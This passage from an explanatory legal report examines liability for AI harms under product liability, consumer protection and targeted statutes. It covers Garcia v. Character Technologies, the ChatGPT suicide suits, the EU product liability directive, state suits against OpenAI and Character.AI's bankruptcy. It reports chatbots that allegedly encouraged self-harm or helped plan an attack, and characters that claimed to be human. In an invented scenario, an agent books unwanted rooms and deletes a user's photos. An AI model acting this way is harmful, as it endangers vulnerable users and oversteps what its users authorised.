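| GDPR: correction, complaint and compensation | No | Yes |
| Competition law | Possibly, if the developer dominates its market | Generally no |
| Unfair competition law | Yes, against a competitor | Generally no |

The personality right is the company's best option. Whether a fraud lawsuit exists is a question of fact, and the accusation is damaging, so under the Munich approach the developer would have to show that the accusation was true. As in the United States, the company should still complain to the developer before suing, in case the court follows Berlin's view of AI answers. To recover its lost sales, the company would have to bring a separate claim for damages and prove fault.

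Competition law would help mainly against a company like Google, and it is more useful when a false answer harms a whole trade, as the surgeons alleged, than when the answer names the victim. Unfair competition law would apply if the chatbot belonged to a rival of the victim. It prohibits damaging factual claims about a competitor unless they are demonstrably true, and under the Hamm court's reasoning the rival could not blame the software.

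A private person has no lost sales to claim but, unlike a company, can use a free complaint procedure and may receive compensation for distress. In a small firm, the distinction between person and company can be slight. If the chatbot had named the company's owner as the person accused of fraud, the owner could use the GDPR even though the company could not.

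## When is an AI system a product?

The German claimants wanted to stop false answers. Product liability mainly compensates people for injuries and damaged property, so it rarely helps with that. It fits better when a family blames a chatbot for a relative's death. The family doesn't have to prove carelessness, but must persuade a court that the chatbot is a product and that it was defective.

### Three kinds of defect

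American law recognises three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect affects a single item that differs from its intended design, such as a cracked bottle. A design defect affects every item, because the design itself is unsafe. The third kind is inadequate instructions or warnings about a risk. Copies of a program are normally identical, so most claims over AI systems concern design or warnings.

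A widely used test for design defects comes from the Third Restatement of Torts, a summary of American law that courts often follow. The claimant must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and show that the product was not reasonably safe without it. The court weighs the harm the alternative would have prevented against its cost and any loss of usefulness.

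Suppose a companion chatbot has a million users, of whom 50,000 are children. The parents of an injured child propose an age check that costs $1 per user. It would keep out 90% of the children but mistakenly lock out 2% of the adults. A jury would have to weigh the protection of 45,000 children against a cost of $1 million and the exclusion of 19,000 adults. The parents would also have to show that the check would probably have stopped their child. If the child was using an older brother's account, the parents might lose even if the jury found the design defective.

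This test makes strict liability for a design closely resemble negligence, since both depend on whether the developer had a reasonable alternative. Some states make the claim easier. Florida's Supreme Court declined in 2015 to require proof of an alternative design, and lets claimants rely on what an ordinary consumer would expect. Claimants in California can also rely on consumer expectations, or they can show that the design caused the injury, in which case the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Several of the main chatbot lawsuits are in these two states.

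### Why courts excluded software and ideas

Courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Product liability developed around physical objects, and the older Second Restatement's examples of products include a car, a water heater and a chair.

Judges have also been reluctant to make authors and publishers pay for harmful ideas regardless of fault. In 1991 a federal appeals court considered the case of two readers who had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to identify wild mushrooms, eaten poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The court held that product liability covered the physical book but not the ideas in it, because strict liability could discourage people from sharing ideas. It contrasted the book with aviation charts, which other courts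 had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It suggested that software that fails to work as designed might also be a product.

Courts have since applied this distinction to games and apps. A federal court in Connecticut dismissed a mother's product claim that a video game's expressive content had inspired a player to stab her son. A Florida trial court, however, held that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product in a case where an injured person alleged that the app had distracted a driver. Courts have disagreed about social media. One California judge thought Facebook was more like a service, while another allowed product claims over particular functions of the platforms.

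A chatbot has something in common with both the chart and the encyclopedia. It is a working tool, but what it produces is text.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app whose chatbots play fictional characters, celebrities and other roles. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, began using it in April 2023. He mostly talked with characters from the television series *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations became romantic and sexual. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within a couple of months, grew withdrawn and quit his school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. Setzer died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters.

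Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The defendants argued that the app was a service and that the First Amendment protected its output. In an order filed on 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, to continue. At this stage she had to assume that Garcia's account was true.

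Conway distinguished complaints about the app's design from complaints about the characters' messages. Garcia complained that the app was designed without age confirmation, a reporting mechanism or a way for users to exclude indecent content, and that it gave its characters human mannerisms. The characters wrote things like "Uhm", appeared to be typing and often insisted that they were real people. Garcia also objected to the characters' sexual messages and remarks about suicide. Conway held that the app was a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app". Her ruling did not extend to claims arising from ideas or expressions within the app.

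She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. The missing age check fits this reasoning best, since a check could have kept a child out whatever the characters wrote. But the app was rated for ages 12 and over at the time, so a check would have excluded Sewell only if the company had also raised the minimum age.

The human mannerisms are harder to separate from expression, because a chatbot seems human largely through its words. Conway's reasoning could also apply to more cases than she intended. A video game's violence is a design choice too, and no player would see it if the developer had designed the game differently. A later court will probably need a narrower test, such as whether the developer could have prevented the harm without restricting what the system may express.

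The failure-to-warn claim also survived. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the risks. The defendants objected that she had not shown a habit of reading warnings or monitoring his use of technology, but Conway knew of no authority that required her to show this.

Conway held that Google could be liable as a component maker even though it had not released the app. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google and that the app depended on Google's computing services. Under Florida law, a component maker can be liable if the component itself was defective, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating it and the integration caused the defect. A company that supplies a model for another business's chatbot could therefore face a product claim alongside that business.

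Conway's view on whether a language model's output is speech was provisional. The defendants compared the characters with those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. She replied that they had not explained why words assembled by a language model are speech, and she was "not prepared to hold" that they were at this stage. The free-speech organisation FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls her analysis cursory. The wider dispute about AI output and free speech continues.

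The defendants sought an early appeal, but Conway refused permission in July 2025. On 7 January 2026, the parties announced a settlement on largely undisclosed terms, according to lawyer Gary Rinkerman's *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (2026). No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the product ruling.

### How firm was the ruling?

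Lawyers have described the order with different degrees of confidence. Morrison Foerster's title presents it as giving software in general a new status. *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025), a law firm article, keeps closer to the order by emphasising that the defect has to arise from the app's design. Conway did write that Character.AI "is a product", but only about a particular set of claims and before anyone had presented evidence. She was also a federal trial judge applying Florida law, so Florida's own courts do not have to follow her.

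Eric Goldman also cautioned on his blog, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, that early victories like Garcia's might give claimants false hope about how such lawsuits will end. Her claim could still have failed on causation, for instance if the evidence had shown that an age check or a warning would have made no difference. An early win still gives claimants bargaining power, because the developer then faces the cost of disclosing documents and preparing for trial.

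### Raine and the other ChatGPT cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court on 26 August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide in April. He had started using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes. His parents allege that ChatGPT later encouraged his self-harm and gave him instructions. Their amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* includes strict liability and negligence claims over both ChatGPT's design and its lack of warnings.

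Part of the Raines' case resembles an alternative-design argument. They allege that OpenAI already had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). This could help show that a safeguard was technically possible. The Raines would still have to show that the safeguard would have worked in long, ambiguous conversations, which are harder to recognise than a request for song lyrics.

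OpenAI replied that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions, as Kang (2025) reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that Adam had been "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Bloomberg's Rachel Metz. American product law generally expects manufacturers to plan for foreseeable misuse, so banning a use in the terms may not be enough to protect a developer. The ban could even count against the developer if it shows the developer anticipated the danger.

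On 3 February 2026 a judge coordinated Raine with other California lawsuits under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court, 2026). The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) puts the total at twelve cases. Coordination lets one judge manage similar cases together. The title doesn't mean the court has accepted ChatGPT as a product.

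Garcia's distinction is harder to apply in the lawsuits that concern adults. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) reports that the family of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, blames his death on ChatGPT after its upgrade to GPT-4o. An age check would not have excluded him, so a claim like his family's has to depend more on how the model responds to a user in distress. OpenAI can describe those responses as expression.

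In April 2026, Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, refused to pause a wrongful death suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) describes a dispute about whether the case should wait for related state lawsuits, which is separate from whether the chatbot is a product.

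That question is central to three suits in Florida over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, who represents a victim's estate, alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. According to Rinkerman, she argues in her May 2026 complaint that ChatGPT lacked a way to refer dangerous conversations to a human reviewer, and she notes that OpenAI itself calls ChatGPT a product. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits. It argues that ChatGPT cannot be a product and that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

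Both sides can draw on the older cases. OpenAI's argument resembles the mushroom ruling, because a library book could supply the same facts. Joshi's argument about a human reviewer concerns how the system operates, and a book has no equivalent function. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

### Europe settles the question for software

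The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) expressly includes software in its definition of a product, whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud. It treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software falls outside the Directive if nobody supplies it commercially. A free chatbot can count as commercial, particularly if users provide personal data in exchange and the company uses that data for more than security or compatibility.

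The new rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and member states have to put them into national law by 9 December. The original text had "after 9 December", a date that the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* still gives. This left a one-day gap, because the old directive covers only products from before 9 December. The EU corrected the text in May 2026.

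A chatbot already on the market does not automatically come under the new rules. But if an update or its own continuous learning substantially modifies the chatbot, the modified version counts as newly placed on the market. An update that creates a new hazard the developer had not foreseen might be a substantial modification, while a minor repair would not.

The Directive raises a problem similar to the one in Garcia. According to its introductory notes, information is not a product, so the rules do not cover the content of media files or e-books. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of print in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

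If a chatbot made the same mistake, its developer could rely on the newspaper case. The injured person could answer that the newspaper merely printed a columnist's advice, while the chatbot's software generated the error as it ran. According to the notes, software can cause damage "through its execution", which partly supports this answer. But the notes do not cover how to classify text that an AI system generates.

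### Who can claim, and for what?

Any natural person who suffers a covered type of damage can claim, including a bystander who never used the product. Heirs and insurers can take over the claim, and consumer groups can bring one on people's behalf if national law allows. A company cannot claim for its own losses.

The main defendant is the manufacturer. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, so a person injured by a chatbot might sue both the business that offers it and the developer of the underlying model. A business also counts as a manufacturer if it puts its own name on somebody else's system, or if it substantially modifies a system outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market.

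If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue its importer or its authorised representative. This would matter for an American chatbot, although one that users reach directly through a website may not have an importer. Distributors become liable only if the victim cannot identify a responsible business in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month.

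The Directive covers three types of damage:

- Death and personal injury, including psychological harm that medical professionals recognise and certify.
- Damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work.
- Destruction or corruption of data, unless the person uses the data for work.

The rules for mixed use differ between property and data. Someone who uses a laptop for both work and leisure can claim for the laptop if defective software destroys it, but cannot claim for files used for both if the software only deletes those files.

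Victims can recover financial losses, such as medical bills and lost income, that result from covered damage. They can also claim for pain and suffering if national law allows it. Pure economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not give rise to a claim by themselves, though a victim may still have a claim under another law, such as the GDPR.

### Proving a defect inside an AI system

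A product is defective under the Directive if it does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A claimant does not have to design a safer alternative, although evidence that one existed could help. A better product on the market does not by itself make an older one defective.

Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Courts must also consider foreseeable use, which includes some misuse and the likely behaviour of children. These rules would weaken some of OpenAI's arguments in Raine if the same facts arose in Europe. A developer could not exclude its liability in its terms of use, but a court could reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault.

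The developer normally holds the records that show how its system works, so a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the developer to present technical material in an understandable form, since a claimant would learn little from millions of lines of raw logs.

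The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. In some situations, the court will presume part of this:

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant did not disclose evidence it had to disclose | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use | A defect |
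| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of damage | The causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last rule is particularly relevant to AI because the claimant does not have to explain how the model works, or how its complexity makes proof harder. If a chatbot's advice led to an injury, an expert might show that a defect was the likely cause without finding the error inside the model. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that a properly working version would have given the same answer.

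A developer can also use the state-of-the-art defence by proving that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available would not have revealed the defect. Its own ignorance is not enough, so a published paper describing the problem could defeat the defence even if nobody at the company had read it. For software, the knowledge that counts includes anything discovered while the developer still controls the product, including through its ability to supply updates. A developer might have this defence when it releases a chatbot but lose it a year later, once researchers have discovered the flaw.

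Member states can keep existing rules that deny this defence or, in the public interest, remove it for specific categories of products. An AI developer could therefore still face different outcomes in different EU countries. The developer also cannot escape liability merely because a defect appeared after release, if the defect came from software within the developer's control. Without this rule, developers could avoid liability for defects that arise as a system continues to learn.

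### Two broader proposals

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would have accompanied the product rules and helped claimants in fault-based cases through disclosure and presumptions. It would also have covered more claimants and kinds of harm than those rules, allowing both companies and individuals to claim for any damage that national law recognises, according to EUbusiness. In February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it formally withdrew it later that year.

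The company in case B therefore lost a possible aid to proving fault. Even with that aid, it would have needed a claim under national law to get compensation.

US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim, which would avoid much of the argument over whether a chatbot is a service. Its definition of harm, as introduced, includes financial and reputational injury, so it would be considerably broader than the European Directive and might help the company in case B. Beyond this bill, Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push in Congress for civil and criminal liability when people misuse advanced AI models.

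### Cases A, B and C under the Directive

None of the three invented cases is covered as it stands, but one additional fact can change that.

| Case | Original harm | Additional fact |
|---|---|---|
| A: fake sexual video | Invasion of privacy: not covered | The person develops a diagnosed depressive illness: covered type of damage |
| B: invented fraud lawsuit | A company's lost reputation and sales: not covered | The owner develops a diagnosed illness: covered for the owner, but not the company's losses |
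| C: five hotel rooms | Pure economic loss: not covered | The agent also deletes the traveller's family photographs: lost data covered, but not the hotel bill |

In case A, a diagnosis would allow the victim to claim for therapy and lost income, but only if they proved that the AI tool was defective and caused the illness. The developer might argue that the tool worked properly and that its user chose to harm someone. Under the Directive, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, but that rule helps only once the victim has proved a defect. The victim would have a stronger case against a developer that left out basic safeguards or marketed the tool for making sexual images. Even a successful claim would bring only compensation, so the victim would need another law to have the video removed.

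The owner in case B would also face the objection that the false accusation is information. The Directive would not cover the company's loss of customers even if a court accepted that the chatbot was defective.

In case C, suppose the traveller pays €900 for the unwanted rooms and €300 to a specialist who recovers the deleted photographs. The Directive could cover the €300 but not the €900, although the same faulty agent caused both losses. If the traveller could restore the photographs from a free backup, the deletion would normally cause no financial loss to compensate. If the traveller sold the photographs professionally, the €300 would be excluded as well.

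## What can consumer protection law and public enforcers do?

A family that sues over a defective chatbot has to prove that the defect caused a particular injury. Under consumer protection law, a public official can sue over what the company promised and sold without finding a victim who can prove this. The official may win penalties and changes to the product, but the people the AI harmed may not get any money.

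### Deception and unfairness

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a federal ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Deception and unfairness have separate tests.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances, on a point that matters to their decisions. Leaving out an important fact can be deceptive too. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone.

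A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. A company can break this rule without making a false statement.

Suppose a company advertises a homework chatbot as "safe for children", although in its own tests the chatbot encouraged self-harm in 3 of 100 conversations about sadness. To argue deception, an enforcer would compare the advert with the test results. If the company had promised nothing, the enforcer could still argue unfairness. Parents could hardly avoid a danger that the company did not disclose, so the argument would probably depend on how much useful conversation a safer design would lose. Design-defect claims involve a similar weighing of risks and benefits.

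Both tests concern what is likely to happen to consumers in general, so an enforcer does not have to prove that a particular child was harmed. Enforcers can also demand a company's internal documents before they sue. Mark Walters did not have that power, and he lost his defamation case against OpenAI partly for lack of evidence of fault.

Consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act, but every state has a similar law. State attorneys general enforce these laws, many of which also let consumers sue. New York's law, for example, lets a deceived consumer recover the actual loss or $50, whichever is greater. Private consumer groups have a smaller role in the United States than in Germany, where one brought the unfair competition case over the beauty clinic's chatbot.

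### The DoNotPay order

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC's complaint, the company told customers that they could sue for assault without a lawyer and generate valid legal documents in no time. It also offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only an email address. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features.

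The company settled. Under the final order of February 2025, it had to pay $193,000 and tell people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features. It may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence to support the claim.

An advertiser must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so the FTC could base its case on the missing tests. It did not need to find a customer who had lost a lawsuit because of a badly drafted document.

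However, DoNotPay could comply with the order by changing its adverts without changing the chatbot. Deception law gives companies a reason to promise less, but not always to make their products safer.

### Deleting the model

The FTC has sometimes gone further and made a company destroy what it built. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, the company told users that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, but for most users it was on by default and they could not turn it off. The company also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, after promising to delete them, and used customers' photos to develop face recognition technology that it sold to other businesses.

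Under a 2021 settlement with the FTC, Everalbum had to delete the photos of former users, the face data it had extracted without consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos. It paid no penalty. If the FTC had required it to delete only the photos, the company could have kept most of what it had gained from them.

This remedy suits harms that come from how a developer obtained its data. It would be much more drastic if the unlawfully collected chats were only a small part of the trillions of words used to train a large language model, and a judge might well find it disproportionate. It also fits case B badly, because the invented fraud lawsuit was not in anybody's data, so there is no tainted material to trace.

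### Florida's complaint against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* describes the suit as apparently the first of its kind by a state against the company. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) brings ten counts over the same conduct. The table groups these counts.

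| Florida's label | What the state has to establish |
|---|---|
| Unfair practices | Substantial injury that users could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh |
| Unconscionable practices | Users had no meaningful choice, and the terms were unreasonably one-sided |
| Deceptive practices | Statements or omissions likely to mislead a reasonable consumer |
| Unfair collection of children's data | Data collection from under-13s without proper notice and parental consent |
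| Negligence and gross negligence (two counts) | Carelessness, or reckless disregard of a serious danger, that caused harm |
| Product liability (two counts) | ChatGPT is a product, and its design or lack of warnings caused harm |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | False statements that consumers relied on |
| Public nuisance | Conduct that harms public health or annoys the community |

For the deception count, Florida collected advertising in which OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" and promoted it for managing healthcare and running a 2,000-acre farm. Florida alleges that these adverts did not disclose that ChatGPT makes mistakes. To show that it does, the state cites research by broadcasters in which about 45% of chatbot answers about world events contained errors. Under consumer law, Florida can use all of these errors together as evidence against a promise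 of reliability, whereas in a defamation suit each error would matter only to the person it concerned.

That evidence has gaps. The 45% figure covers several companies' chatbots and only questions about the news, which are not much like questions about crops. OpenAI can also point to ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes, and argue that some of its slogans are vague praise, which courts generally don't treat as deceptive because reasonable consumers don't rely on it. Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" might qualify. The statement about teenagers is more specific, and parents have a good reason to rely on it.

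In the count on children's data, Florida bases a state-law claim on a federal standard. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires parental consent before an online service knowingly collects personal information from a child under 13. Florida expressly disclaims any federal claim and argues instead that breaking the federal standard is an unfair practice under state law. This should make it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court.

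The negligence and product counts raise the same difficulties as private lawsuits, since Florida must prove that OpenAI's conduct caused harm. They may still be useful because Florida's consumer statute does not apply to claims for personal injury or death.

Florida is seeking court orders against misleading statements and against collecting children's data without consent. It also seeks damages and penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, including violations that OpenAI should have known about. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. For a misleading advert seen by 50,000 parents, the maximum would be $500 million if the court counted each viewing and $10,000 if it counted the advert once.

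### Eight more states

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI, each in its own courts. The states share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety while ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also allege that OpenAI used children's data without proper consent.

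The legal claims vary with each state's statutes. Nebraska relies on two general consumer laws and its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026). Montana adds a privacy claim. Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

The states want civil penalties, damages and court-ordered changes to ChatGPT. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some also ask for limits on self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. That request will be hard to justify under consumer protection law, because courts normally fit an injunction to the proven violation, and a misleading statement to parents about ChatGPT has little to do with how OpenAI trains its next model. Iowa's agent-testing count might be more closely connected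 to the request.

OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It wants states to regulate the whole industry rather than one company. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) predicts that OpenAI will argue in court that ChatGPT's output is protected speech and that the people who came to harm were already in crisis. The argument about existing crises is weaker here than in a wrongful death suit, because a safety claim can mislead parents whatever caused a particular death. The states have also tried to weaken the free speech argument by challenging OpenAI's own statements, since the First Amendment gives little protection to misleading advertising.

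New Mexico's case against Meta is the model for these suits. The state argued that Meta had told the public its platforms were safe for children when it knew they weren't, and a jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties under the state's Unfair Practices Act. The Act allows at most $5,000 per violation, so the award implies at least 75,000 violations. In August a judge ordered another $567 million in relief. The case is only a partial guide, because OpenAI made different promises about a different product.

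Texas also sued OpenAI and Altman under its consumer protection laws on 23 October, as Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports. California sued in November over allegedly deceptive safety claims, and Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes a nuisance claim like Florida's. If courts issue different orders about age checks or warnings, OpenAI may find it easier to apply the strictest one everywhere.

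### When the defendant cannot pay

Penalties and damages are worth little if the company cannot pay them. Kentucky sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, early in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot. On 12 October, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware, a procedure in which a business reorganises or sells its assets under court supervision.

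A company's bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against it. A state can usually continue a case that protects public safety or consumers, and can obtain an order about the company's conduct, but it has to seek any money through the bankruptcy, like other creditors.

In December, Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that a buyer had bid over $32 million for the platform, subject to court approval. Suppose legal costs and secured lenders take $20 million of $32 million, and everyone else is owed $60 million. The remaining $12 million would pay 20 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $1 million claim over a child's injury would receive $200,000. In a liquidation, civil penalties generally rank behind claims for compensation, so the states might get nothing. The family would recover more if it could also hold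 a solvent company liable, as Megan Garcia tried to do when she sued Google along with Character Technologies.

The users' chats were among the assets for sale. On 14 October a coalition of attorneys general told the court that any sale had to deal with child safety and privacy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) points out that this filing only reserved the states' right to object. In November, 41 states and the District of Columbia jointly objected, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

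They said the sale would cover more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) lists what the buyer would get, including chat histories linked to user profiles, IP addresses and the risk scores the company had given users it flagged. Some people had confided in characters that posed as therapists or doctors. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only publicly named bidder had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it.

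The states' best argument was that Character.AI had broken a promise, because it had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information. The FTC made the same argument in 2000 against Toysmart, a failed online toy shop that tried to sell its customer list after promising never to share it. Congress later amended the Bankruptcy Code so that, if a company's policy forbids the transfer of personal data, a sale must either comply with the policy or get the court's specific approval. The court can give that approval only after an independent ombudsman has had a chance to advise on privacy, so the promise slows a sale but may not prevent it.

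Character.AI announced in December that its service will continue and that adults' data will move to the buyer, but the accounts and data of under-18s will not. A buyer in a bankruptcy sale usually takes the assets free of most old claims, so the states needed to settle their conditions before the sale.

### Who gets the money, and who chooses the cases

Civil penalties normally go to the government. A court can also order refunds or damages, but refunds only return what customers paid, and many people use ChatGPT for free. Florida's suit against OpenAI is not a class action (Levine, 2026, *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*), so a bereaved family cannot join it to claim compensation and would have to bring its own case.

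In 2021 the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the FTC could no longer use its main route into federal court to recover consumers' money. The agency still has slower routes. It can also seek more than $50,000 for each violation of an existing order, but a company that violates the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices for the first time often faces no penalty.

Enforcers also decide whom to pursue, and a victim cannot make them file a lawsuit. They can also change their minds. In 2024 the FTC obtained an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce detailed fake customer reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, the agency cancelled the order, concluding that the original complaint had not established a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. State politics matters too. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI on 14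 October are Republicans, although the 42 who opposed the sale of Character.AI's chats include members of both parties.

### Case A: a victim who never used the tool

A deception claim does little to help the person in the fake sexual video, who did not buy anything or read an advert. If the tool's developer had promised that its filters blocked nude images of real people, an attorney general could sue over that promise, but the misled customers would be the people who were trying to make such images.

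Unfairness fits better, because the injury is serious and the victim could not have avoided it. The FTC and Nevada used this theory against MyEx, a website that published intimate pictures without consent and charged people to remove them. In 2018 a federal court shut the site down and ordered its operators to pay more than $2 million. The people in the pictures had not signed up to MyEx, so a victim does not always have to be a customer. But MyEx published the pictures itself. A developer whose tool has lawful uses could cite the Rytr decision to argue that possible misuse by customers is not enough for an unfairness claim.

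State and local enforcers may be more willing to act. Arizona's attorney general announced an investigation into reports that people used Grok to make non-consensual images (*Attorney General Mayes Announces Investigation into X's AI Chatbot*). In 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 "nudification" websites under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a public enforcer treat the breach of another statute as unfair competition. Several sites went offline. The victim in case A could not have brought that suit, because a private claimant under the same law must have lost money or property.

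Such a case can stop a tool from producing more videos, which the victim's own lawsuit might not do. To have the existing video taken down, the victim would need to send the platform a removal notice, backed by the FTC's power to enforce the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

### Case B: a company as the victim

The company that a chatbot falsely linked to a fraud lawsuit was not the developer's customer either. The people who read the answer were the developer's customers and the company's potential customers. State laws differ on whether the company can sue because someone else was misled. New York law let the voice actors sue Lovo on that basis. In 2015 a Florida appeals court allowed a cruise business to pursue a similar claim over an "F" rating from the Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that grades companies. The business did not have to be a consumer, but it had to show that the rating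 harmed consumers.

Several states have also adopted a uniform law on deceptive trade practices, which forbids disparaging another business with false statements of fact. A company that is likely to suffer damage can ask for an injunction without proving lost profits or an intent to deceive. Wolf River Electric included such a claim in its suit against Google. The uniform law exempts publishers who do not know that material is deceptive, so a developer might claim the exemption until somebody complains.

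An attorney general's suit over ChatGPT's reliability would help the company less, and could hurt it. If a court ordered OpenAI to warn users more clearly about false answers, future readers might be more careful. But OpenAI could cite the new warning in its defence when the company sued for defamation, just as it successfully cited its existing warnings when Walters sued.

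## What do laws written for one AI harm add?

The person in case A never bought the tool that made the fake sexual video, so consumer protection law helps them only indirectly. Copyright and product liability fit no better, because lawmakers and judges developed them for other harms. A legislature writing a statute for one specific harm can make the person depicted the claimant, drop any need to prove financial loss, rule out a particular defence and set a deadline in hours. But even a statute that describes a victim's situation exactly may give the victim no right to sue.

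### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) creates a criminal offence and a removal duty for platforms. It covers both real intimate images and "digital forgeries", which are computer-made or altered images that a reasonable person could not distinguish from authentic ones.

For a forgery showing an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published it online without the person's consent. They must also prove that:

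- the person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting;
- the image was not a matter of public concern;
- the defendant intended the publication to cause harm, or it did cause harm.

Psychological harm is enough. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a child. Threatening to publish a forgery is also a crime, but making one and keeping it private is not an offence under the Act.

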